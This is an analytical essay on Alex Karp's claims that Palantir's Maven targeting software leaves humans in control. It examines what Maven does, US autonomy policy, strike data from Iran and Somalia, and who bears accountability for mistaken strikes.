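# Alex Karp on human control and accountability in AI targeting

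## Palantir's targeting software and the meanings of human control

Alex Karp is the co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company whose software combines data from many sources so that people can search, map and act on it. The Central Intelligence Agency was an early funder, and armed forces are among the company's main customers. Its best-known military product is the Maven Smart System (Maven), which US forces use to find targets, plan strikes and check the results. NATO also uses it. On 27 November 2026 Karp attended a ceremony in Warsaw at which Poland bought five years of access for about $300 million, as Weeks reported in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (2026). The Polish defence ministry said its forces would run the software on their own closed network and that Palantir would have no access to the data.

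Karp says that targeting software supports human decisions and leaves people able to stop a strike. Critics answer that people under time pressure tend to accept its suggestions. To assess the two positions, readers need to know what Maven does, what its users do, and how the various arrangements called "human control" differ.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply AI to military imagery. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Project Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, to make a first pass through the footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since, according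 to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

The work then expanded from labelling video to running much of an operation from one screen. By May 2025, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months.

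On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memo directing that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that he wanted the system to have stable funding. The memo also promised testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026), but accountability for a program's performance does not necessarily establish who is responsible when a strike kills the wrong people.

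Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in early August that the change was still under way, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyber, now have Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

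### One strike, step by step

CSIS pieced together how Maven works from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and reporting by Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven. A simple strike works as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combine the data | Brings satellite and drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one live map | Reads the map and moves between sources |
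| 2. Detect an object | Finds a possible target in the video, labels it and draws a yellow box round it | Reviews the label and validates it |
| 3. Select a target | Displays the detection alongside other data about the area | Picks the detection as a target |
| 4. Compare weapons | Proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares the options and chooses one |
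| 5. Order the strike | Provides the order function in the same interface | Gives the order |
| 6. Monitor the result | Shows sensor feeds of the place after the strike | Watches the feeds and assesses the effect |

A person acts at every step, and nothing happens to the target until somebody gives the order in step 5. But the software strongly influences what that person is deciding about. An object that the detection models miss gets no yellow box. A hurried user will look first at the weapon ranked highest. If one of the sources in step 1 is years out of date (US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 of them in 2024), its information will still be out of date when it appears on a live map.

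Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's large language model, Claude, which lets the software propose what to attack, whereas the older detection models only marked what was in an image. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic over limits on how the military may use Claude, and has signed up other AI companies.

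The best argument for this software is that it could collect data for analysts and leave them far more time to think about whether a target is what it seems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

It could also let a commander employ fewer people, or strike more targets with the same number. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. That is an impressive gain in productivity, but it also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting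 and Planning*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that conventional planning draws on numerous planners with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reaches its proposal. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this, and the staffing comparison doesn't measure them.

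### In the loop, on the loop, and decision support

Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road and an officer is sitting at a screen. How much the officer controls depends on how the targeting system is set up, and the easiest way to tell the setups apart is to ask what happens if the officer does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the system does not strike a target until a person approves it. It may find the launcher and line up a weapon, but it does not fire if the officer does nothing.

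With a human on the loop, an officer can watch the attack develop and call it off, but the weapon fires unless the officer intervenes.

A weapon can also be fully autonomous, with the human "out of the loop". After someone switches it on, it finds and attacks launchers with no further human action.

A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person makes the formal decision. It might show the officer the launcher and suggest the nearest armed aircraft, but the officer has to order the attack. The term describes what the software does, while the "loop" terms describe when a person has to act, so both kinds of term can apply to the same strike. Maven, as CSIS describes it, is a decision support system with a human in the loop.

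None of these terms describes how good the decision was. One officer in the loop might spend twenty minutes on the launcher, reviewing the footage and asking who else uses the road, while another might approve it in ten seconds because forty more targets are waiting. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that somebody who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgment. Much of the disagreement between Karp and his critics is about whether officers using Maven are more like the first officer or the second.

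### What US policy requires

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. In a separate note on the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that requiring human judgment does not mean requiring a human in the loop. A commander can meet the standard by studying the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously.

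The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires developers to test the weapons it covers under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons, and versions that differ substantially from ones already approved, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

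Maven appears to fall outside all of this. The directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Maven displays, ranks and recommends targets, but the missile does the damage. Under the directive, a guided missile that flies to a target chosen by a person is a semi-autonomous, "human in the loop" weapon, however the target first came to that person's attention. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind whoever orders the strike, but the directive sets no testing or approval requirement for the software that put the target on the screen.

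This reading is an inference from the wording, but Congress seems to share it. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the annual defence bill, would extend the policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", which implies that the directive does not already cover such systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, as a weapon system.

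According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate's version instead keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, and tries to specify what it requires. Systems would have to let people intervene or break off, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The records may matter most for accountability, since without them an investigator has little chance of working out why a target was on a list. Both texts are committee drafts and not law.

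On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the rewrite cut back testing or human judgment. His questions covered targeting recommendations from decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The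 2023 text is therefore the latest one available to the public, though it may no longer be in force.

### How much the US used Maven in Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military affairs site War on the Rocks, which Weeks quotes, reports that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. This figure is similar in scale but doesn't quite confirm the CSIS figure, because targets on a list have not necessarily been struck.

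They differ more on how unusual the pace was. CSIS puts it at ten times what was possible before Maven, while War on the Rocks says it was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They evidently use different baselines, and the comparison with 2003 is easier to interpret because it refers to an actual campaign.

The firmest figure for the whole campaign comes from the White House, which on 8 April counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Klare reports that these included over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, but the press documented damage to civilian buildings, and one strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab.

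The 13,000 is a count of targets, not individual strikes, and it does not separate out those that Maven helped select. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes, but the Reuters report cited for that number dates from 20 March, less than three weeks before the White House count and well before the 38 days ended. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, so its share was probably large, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

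A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long any one officer had to consider a strike, because many teams were working at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war began. The time each officer had would be much better evidence about human control than the totals, but the published counts don't include it.

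## Karp's claim that people stay in control

Karp has said that AI should help people make decisions rather than decide for them, and that people should be able to stop a system up to the last moment. Neither statement commits him to having a person approve every strike. He has also backed autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with human control being a general principle for him.

### What Karp has said

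Karp made his most formal statement on 6 December 2023 to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between US senators and outside experts. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) set out general principles for AI before turning to defence. One was that AI should "empower, not replace, human decision-making", which he qualified with "to the greatest extent possible". He didn't say who judges what is possible. A commander facing incoming missiles could say there is no time to wait for a person, and Karp's principle would not rule that out.

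He then applied the principle to war, writing that it is "particularly true" where "lives are on the line", and that there is a collective responsibility to "reaffirm — not release ourselves from — the need for human oversight". This is firmer because he didn't qualify it. But oversight can mean much less than deciding, since a general who only reviews strikes after they happen is still overseeing them. Karp also described the purpose of oversight as upholding "democratic norms of privacy, civil liberties, and personal safety", which sounds more like protection for citizens at home than for people living near a target abroad.

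Karp was much more specific about money and procurement. He asked for AI to receive 1 percent of the defence budget, or $8.42 billion. He also proposed that Congress require the Pentagon to buy commercial AI software where a suitable product exists, but he proposed no comparable rule for human oversight.

The remark about stopping a system comes from an interview on 12 May 2026 with UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Karp was talking about the war in Ukraine. *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive* (Litnarovych, 2026) quotes him as saying that Palantir has a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition" by Ukrainian forces. According to UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026), he said that the system has to show "who sees it under what context" and give people the ability "up to the last moment to pull the plug". The reporter paraphrased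 the rest of his statement, including "has to", so it is unclear whether Karp was stating a requirement or describing what the software does.

"Who sees it under what context" is also ambiguous. Karp probably meant that the system controls who may look at which data, but the phrase could also mean that an officer sees the context of a recommendation, such as where the data came from. He made the first point at greater length a month later in *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026* (2026), saying that some battlefield data is very sensitive, that some of it has to reach everyone, and that the difficulty is getting it all onto one screen securely.

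Karp had already written about control in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a July 2023 New York Times essay arguing against a halt to AI development. He accepted that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". He called for guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to other systems, including defence and intelligence networks, and for closer collaboration between human operators and algorithms so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". This supports the general idea that people should be in charge. But an AI program connecting itself to a defence network is a different problem from an officer approving a bad target, and the "creator" of a targeting system is not the officer who uses it.

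Some of his other statements suggest otherwise. In August 2024 he told the New York Times that the Pentagon should keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed, according to Fortune's (2024) paraphrase. He also said that "somewhat autonomous drones" that can kill were close to becoming the most important weapons. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, urge the defence department to become an organisation that can "design, build, and acquire AI weaponry", by which they mean "unmanned drone swarms and robots". A person can still approve an unmanned drone's attacks from a distance, but it would be difficult for a person to approve each attack by a large swarm separately.

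These views needn't contradict each other. Karp may think that people should make the decisions when they use software like Maven, and that the United States also needs weapons that work with less supervision because its adversaries will build them. But he would then be requiring human control only for some systems, rather than for every use of lethal force.

His comments during the Iran war did little to clarify this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 12 March 2026, less than two weeks into the campaign, that the United States could now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". When the interviewer asked about Maven's part in particular strikes, he replied that he "can't go into specifics", as Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars* reported. The interview also touched on the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which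 had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This was an obvious opportunity to say where he would draw the line on autonomy, but Gizmodo quotes nothing from him on autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it quotes him as a defender of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, though he added that it "does not apply to adversaries on the battlefield".

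In the Senate statement, the essay, the opening chapter of the book and the published UNITED24 interview, Karp does not promise that a person will approve every strike. He gives many interviews and may have made that promise in one of them. But if it were a firm commitment, his Senate statement on AI in defence would have been the natural place for it.

### The argument in four steps

Karp hasn't laid out his argument formally. Put together, his remarks suggest something like this:

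1. The software finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person makes the decision.
2. That person can see the basis for the recommendation and can refuse it.
3. Anyone who makes a decision, can see the basis for it and can refuse controls that decision.
4. So the person controls the decision.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. The Senate statement supports step 1, at least as an aim. The remark about pulling the plug supports what step 2 says about refusing.

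The other part of step 2, that an officer can see the basis for a recommendation, is harder to defend. Karp wrote in his 2023 essay that it is "not at all clear", even to the people who build generative AI models, how or why they work. Maven has included such a model since late 2024. An officer may be able to open the video and reports behind a recommendation, but she can't see why the model ranked one site above another.

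Karp could answer that commanders have always relied on analysts without knowing how they think, and that the important thing is being able to check the evidence. That answer works well when the officer is looking at one building, but less well when she has a ranked list of several hundred targets, because she would also need to know what the model missed.

If an officer isn't cleared to see one of the sources, the system may show her a recommendation but hide part of the reason for it. The access controls that Karp presents as a strength would then make step 2 false for her.

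Step 3 is the most doubtful. Its conditions are only that the officer be able to see the evidence and able to refuse. She could meet them even if she had eight seconds to decide, a superior who expected her to approve, or so much confidence in the software that she never looked at the evidence. Few people would say that she was in control in those cases.

### Three cases

Karp's claim that people stay in control would be largely right if officers always used Maven carefully. For example, when the software recommends a building as an enemy command post, an officer might watch the recent footage, read the intelligence reports and ask who lives next door before ordering the strike. Everything he has said about control fits that case, and his argument holds. But the software would also let her order the strike after a glance, and Karp counts speed among the technology's benefits.

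Now suppose that the system will launch the strike in five minutes unless she stops it. She can still stop it up to the last moment, so this fits Karp's remark to UNITED24. It fits "empower, not replace" badly, because if she does nothing, the building is destroyed without anyone having decided at that moment to destroy it. Step 1 is false. Even so, "to the greatest extent possible" lets a commander say that the fight was moving too fast for anything else.

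A power to stop strikes gives an officer less control than a duty to approve them. If the system lines up 40 strikes in an hour, she might have time to examine only ten. The other 30 wait if each strike needs her approval, but they happen without anyone having checked them if strikes go ahead unless she objects. The same difference appears when her connection drops or she leaves the room. An approval also shows investigators that a particular person accepted the strike, whereas her silence could mean that she judged it lawful or that she never saw it.

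Requiring approval doesn't guarantee review, since a hurried officer could approve all 40 without reading them. She also needs the power to stop an attack she has already ordered, for example if a bus pulls up outside the building. Karp may have meant this kind of late abort in addition to an earlier decision, but his quoted words would also fit a power to stop without prior approval.

Other people at Palantir have been more precise about what the software allows. Six days before Karp spoke to UNITED24, Rozouvan (2026) interviewed Polly Scully, who leads the company's UK defence work, for *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. Scully said a human remains in the loop but the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", depending on how far the military wants to automate targeting within the law. Another Palantir representative described the software sending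 a message over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot would only need to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

The missile in that example doesn't launch by itself, so the strike wouldn't go ahead just because nobody stopped it. But the pilot might know little about the target beyond what was in the message, and could easily assume that the sender had checked it. Scully's comment is more important because it means that the customer chooses how much to automate. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Fortune (2026) in March, referring to large language models such as Claude. Palantir could therefore probably build in an approval step that no customer can switch off, but Scully described a system that adapts to what each military wants.

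The last case is an officer who approves a target recorded as a weapons depot. The record was correct six years ago, but the building is now a clinic. She reads the record, has time to think, could refuse, and orders the strike. Steps 1 and 2 appear to hold, so by step 3 she controls the decision. Yet she believes she is destroying a depot, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to use her power to stop the strike.

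Karp's remarks on human control apply equally to this strike and to a lawful one. Elsewhere in the Senate statement, though, Karp wrote that AI systems are "only as good as the broader digital foundations" beneath them and urged investment in managing data from end to end, which is the right concern for this case. The argument would be much stronger if step 2 required the officer to see how old each piece of information is and to have the time and means to check it, but Karp's quoted remarks don't include that requirement.

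### What access controls and logs can add

The best reply in Karp's defense is that software can make human decisions traceable. A system like Maven can restrict who sees each source and log who opened a record and when, and who approved the strike. When officers plan a strike through phone calls, slides and several separate programs, investigators may have to piece those facts together from people's memories and scattered files. Older methods also left records, so the size of the improvement is hard to know, but keeping everything in one place should make an investigation easier. In the Senate statement, Karp made the related claim that AI can strengthen investigations into possible violations of the laws of war after an attack.

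Logs could also help establish how long officers spend on each target. If the system records when an officer opened a target and when she approved it, the Pentagon could calculate the typical time between the two. A median of 20 minutes would support Karp's claim that people stay in control, while ten seconds would seriously weaken it. In the clinic case, the log could show who last updated the record and whether the officer opened any recent footage before giving the order. Officers might also check more carefully if they know that somebody may read the log later.

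Albergotti (2025), in *Is Alex Karp for real?*, sees the audit trail in Palantir's software as reflecting Karp's political belief that those in power will eventually have to answer for what they do, through elections or in other ways. Albergotti's example is about immigration enforcement rather than targeting. A future administration could examine the present actions of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

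This kind of accountability works less well for military strikes. A log can record that an officer had the footage open for 90 seconds, but not whether she was paying attention. The armed forces that run the software normally hold the records and can classify them. Under Poland's arrangement, Palantir has no access to the data, which is sensible for security but means the company can't check how Polish officers use the system. If the logs of a strike are classified, American voters can't use them to judge it, and the people living near the target can't vote in American elections.

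## What Karp means by responsible military AI

In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Karp repeatedly called for "responsible" AI. The word has at least three meanings when applied to a company like Palantir. The company is causally responsible for a strike if its software helped cause it. It acts responsibly if it takes care that its software doesn't help kill the wrong people. And it bears responsibility for a bad strike if it has to answer for the strike, for example by explaining what went wrong or paying compensation.

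Karp has claimed that Palantir played a large part in the success of military operations, and has said AI can protect civilians. He has said much less about what the company should be held responsible for when a strike goes wrong.

### Palantir's part in causing strikes

Karp told Axios in 2020 that people use Palantir's technology "on occasion" to target and kill. Input reported him as saying that anyone looking for a terrorist was probably using one Palantir product, and the operation that "actually takes out the person" was probably using another.

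He went further in February 2023, when he said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", according to Dastin (2023). A company spokesperson said the software helps Ukraine target tanks and artillery, among other things. Karp's claim is hard to check, partly because "targeting" could mean anything from spotting a tank to ordering the shot. A month earlier, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian vice prime minister, had described a more limited role. He said that Ukraine collected information on enemy movements in a system such as Palantir's, and that its military then decided what to do. By May 2026 Karp's own wording was more modest. He told UNITED24 Media of a "very large role" in target acquisition, which normally means finding and locating targets and is only part of targeting.

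Answering a question about generative AI at the event where he made the 2023 claim, Karp said that people needed to consider the ethics before deploying software that could act independently. He also asked who is responsible if an algorithm produces a military decision "and it goes wrong". Dastin reports no answer to his question.

Helping to cause something doesn't automatically make a company blameworthy. A carmaker contributes to every crash involving its cars, but people blame it only if something like the brakes was defective. Still, if Palantir takes credit for most of a country's targeting, it can't plausibly say it had no part in the mistakes.

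### Whether AI protects civilians

In the Senate statement, Karp wrote that AI could improve the "speed, clarity, and accuracy" with which forces understand a battlefield, "potentially limiting civilian harm". This could well happen, since an officer who has live footage of an ammunition depot, rather than last week's photograph, can see a bus outside and wait until it leaves.

But better software also lets a force strike more often, so Karp's claim could be true of individual strikes without being true of the war as a whole. If the software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but the force carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

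The best-known attempt to test the claim with numbers concerns Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed strikes there for Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in war, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Airwars worked with an American news site on the analysis, which also appeared as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

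| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 extra deaths reflect the higher rate. If AI had made each strike safer and nothing else had changed, that rate should have fallen.

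However, other changes could account for the whole increase. Shortly before Project Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

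A better test would compare strikes made with and without AI in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't make that comparison. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm.

The figures are weaker still as evidence about Palantir. The company stepped in only after Google withdrew in 2018, so the second period begins before its involvement. The early detection models were also less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which Bot Mutiny cites. Those numbers may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on footage from there. Today's models are presumably much better.

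The Somalia data don't establish that AI made strikes deadlier, but they are a reason to doubt confident claims that it makes strikes safer, because supporters of the technology haven't published comparable figures showing that it does. The Pentagon knows far more about its own operations than Airwars does, and could release its data if they showed an improvement.

A case from Syria illustrates a different problem, which greater accuracy would not necessarily solve. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha. According to Shabibi, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was going home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm.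 The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were farm workers. A detection model that finds more vehicles will find more civilian ones too, so somebody still has to work out who is inside. Without the detection, the commander might never have considered attacking that vehicle.

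Somalia also bears on Karp's advice to the Senate about testing. He argued that the only way to make military AI effective and responsible is to expose it continually to realistic conditions, including "real-world operations". Laboratory tests miss problems that turn up in the field, and his example was a series of military experiments, not live strikes. But Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Project Maven's technology, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the wars that got more attention. Mistakes there carried less risk for the military, by Manson's account, but presumably no less for Somalis on the ground. Learning in the field is responsible only if a mistake during testing can't easily kill someone, and Karp's recommendation did not include that condition.

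Palantir has recently put more emphasis on protecting civilians. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that the US military was now better prepared to win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". On the day the Somalia analysis appeared, *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) linked the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. A commercial or political motive doesn't make the claim false, but the spokesperson's reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures. The claim would be more convincing if Palantir published, for example, how often Maven in tests flags a school or hospital as a military site.

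### Who should set the limits

Karp gave his clearest account of who should limit military AI in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, he told Mathews (2026) that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that technology companies should agree on them through a consortium. But he wanted the Pentagon to have a "wide license".

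Karp said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if the United States knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build these products. Since those countries will build them, he said, the Pentagon needs the freedom to use them.

He has a point about some constraints. If one side gives up a technology that wins battles and the other doesn't, the first side may lose, and its soldiers and civilians will suffer. But his argument rules out very heavy constraints at most, so it doesn't justify a wide license. Congress could impose lighter ones, such as requiring targeting software to show the age of every record, or requiring an independent review whenever a strike kills many civilians. China's weapons programmes are a reason to reject such a rule only if it would slow US forces enough to matter.

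His condition is also nearly impossible to meet, because no government can *know* what its rivals won't build. Arms control agreements usually rely on inspections and other ways of catching cheats, which is a much lower standard than certainty. Karp could have said he would accept heavy constraints under a treaty with good inspections, but Mathews quotes no such statement.

The condition also fits poorly with his Senate statement, in which he argued that AI would greatly improve the US armed forces "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries". Together, these positions mean that the United States should adopt military AI whatever its rivals do, but should accept heavy legal constraints only if they hold back. He also told the Senate that without proper "legislative, ethical, and regulatory standards" the dangers of AI could outweigh its benefits, so he isn't against all rules. He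 wanted the people closest to each industry to help write the rules.

Anthropic, by contrast, insisted that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal appeals court let the designation stand in September, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

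The two companies' positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since Anthropic's two limits still let the military use Claude to recommend targets to a person. They disagree about whether a supplier may rule out some military uses in advance. Karp's replies to Mathews dealt mainly with surveillance. He said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use the products at home, which doesn't address Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons.

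A better argument for Karp's position than the one about rivals is that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and that a company able to restrict its product in the middle of a war might endanger troops. This is a good reason for elected officials to have the final say. However, a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose doesn't overrule anybody, because the government can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has done.

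The democratic argument also doesn't explain why Karp wants companies to set limits on domestic agencies, which answer to the same elected government. He defended the difference by saying the military uses these products against "someone who's trying to kill our service members". That describes the intended target, but not Barakat or his friends, if his account is true. Foreign civilians can't vote in American elections or rely on the Fourth Amendment, so they arguably need outside limits on the software more than Americans do.

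### Explaining how the software was used

Karp has endorsed one principle that would make it easier to hold companies to account. At the first international summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023, he said that companies like his must be able to explain and verify how their technology has been used, according to Reuters' paraphrase of his remarks, reposted under the title *乌克兰战争*. He also argued there that choosing the right technology would now determine what happens on the battlefield (Capelouto, 2023, *AI and the military*).

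At the same summit, Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, warned against assuming that "only good people" would use such technology. Karp's principle could partly address her concern, because a record of how people used the software would help expose abuse.

Three years later, in the CNBC interview during the Iran war, the interviewer raised reports that the US had used Maven to target Iran's supreme leader, and Karp wouldn't discuss its role in particular strikes. Gizmodo suggests he stayed silent because the details were classified, which is very likely. Karp could face prosecution for revealing them, and he had already told Axios in 2020 that Palantir's contracts limit what he can say. His silence is also consistent with the principle, because a company might be *able* to explain a strike to investigators with security clearances while its chief executive rightly refuses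 to do so on television.

But because of this secrecy, the public hears much more about the software's successes than about its mistakes. In the same interview, Karp said that American resources had "shifted the way in which war is fought", and cited newspaper reports that Palantir was "at the core of everything". He can praise the overall results without revealing secrets, but classification blocks questions about particular failures.

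Probably no one can provide the explanation in private either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that a US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific deadly strike had relied on AI. This is a problem for Karp's claim that AI would strengthen investigations after an attack, because investigators can't ask whether an AI recommendation was faulty if they don't know there was one.

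Either the military didn't keep usable records of that strike, or it kept them and its own spokesperson was wrong about what they showed or couldn't get access to them. Palantir may also be unable to find out what happened where it has no access to the data, as in Poland. To honour Karp's principle in such cases, Palantir would need a contract that gives it or an independent auditor access to the logs after serious harm.

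### Who answers for a bad strike

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK, has been blunter than Karp about who should answer for strikes. A few weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, he told the BBC that armed forces are accountable for how they use the technology. *Not our role* (Gülen, 2026) quotes him as saying "That's not our role" but doesn't give the question he was answering, so Mosley may have meant only decisions about whom to attack.

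He is right about those decisions. A commander chooses whether to strike, the laws of war bind her, and it would be worrying if a software company could share that authority. But Palantir designs the screen, and it can influence how prominently an officer sees the age of a record, or whether the software warns her when two sources disagree. If a bad design hides the fact that a building is now a clinic, the company has contributed to a mistake that the commander couldn't have corrected.

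Critics worry that such a strike could kill people and leave an accountability gap, in which no person or organization can properly be held responsible for the harm. The officer might truthfully say that her screen showed an enemy depot and that she had no reason to doubt it. The agency that supplied the record might likewise say that it never recommended an attack, and Palantir that its software displayed the data its customer had loaded.

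One reply is that the commander is always responsible for what her forces do, so there is no gap. This works if she was careless, for example if she approved 40 strikes without reading them, but less well if she checked everything she reasonably could. In that case, punishing her would be unfair and wouldn't fix the outdated record.

Governments can avoid the gap by deciding beforehand who answers for what. The agency could answer for keeping its records current, Palantir for making their age obvious, and the commander for giving her officers enough time to check. Several people can share responsibility for one death, so Mosley's remark is misleading if it implies that the customer must bear all of it.

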